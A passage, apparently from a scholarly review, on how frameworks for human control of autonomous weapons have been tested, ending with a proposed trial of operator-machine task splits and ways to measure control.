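No government appears to have published an assessment of a particular weapon using any of these versions. Horowitz and Scharre compared their components with several kinds of weapon use, but only in outline, and they had derived the components from those same uses. Ekelhof's mission example is the most detailed application to a real weapon, and it showed that one can argue both for and against the pilot's control. Kwik says the next step is to test his framework against the law of war. He leaves open how much transparency designers must provide and how much surveillance a commander needs before launch, the thresholds a reviewer would want first.

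A proper trial could begin with a mix of scenes that lawyers have already judged lawful or unlawful to attack. Trained soldiers would work through them under time pressure, using the actual sensor, while testers varied how much of the work the machine did. The testers could then see which division of work between soldier and machine produces the fewest wrong strikes.

To test for control, scholars would have to decide beforehand what counts as control. They could count wrong strikes, ask operators whether they felt in control, or measure the time left to call off a strike, but an arrangement that improved one of these measures might leave the others unchanged.
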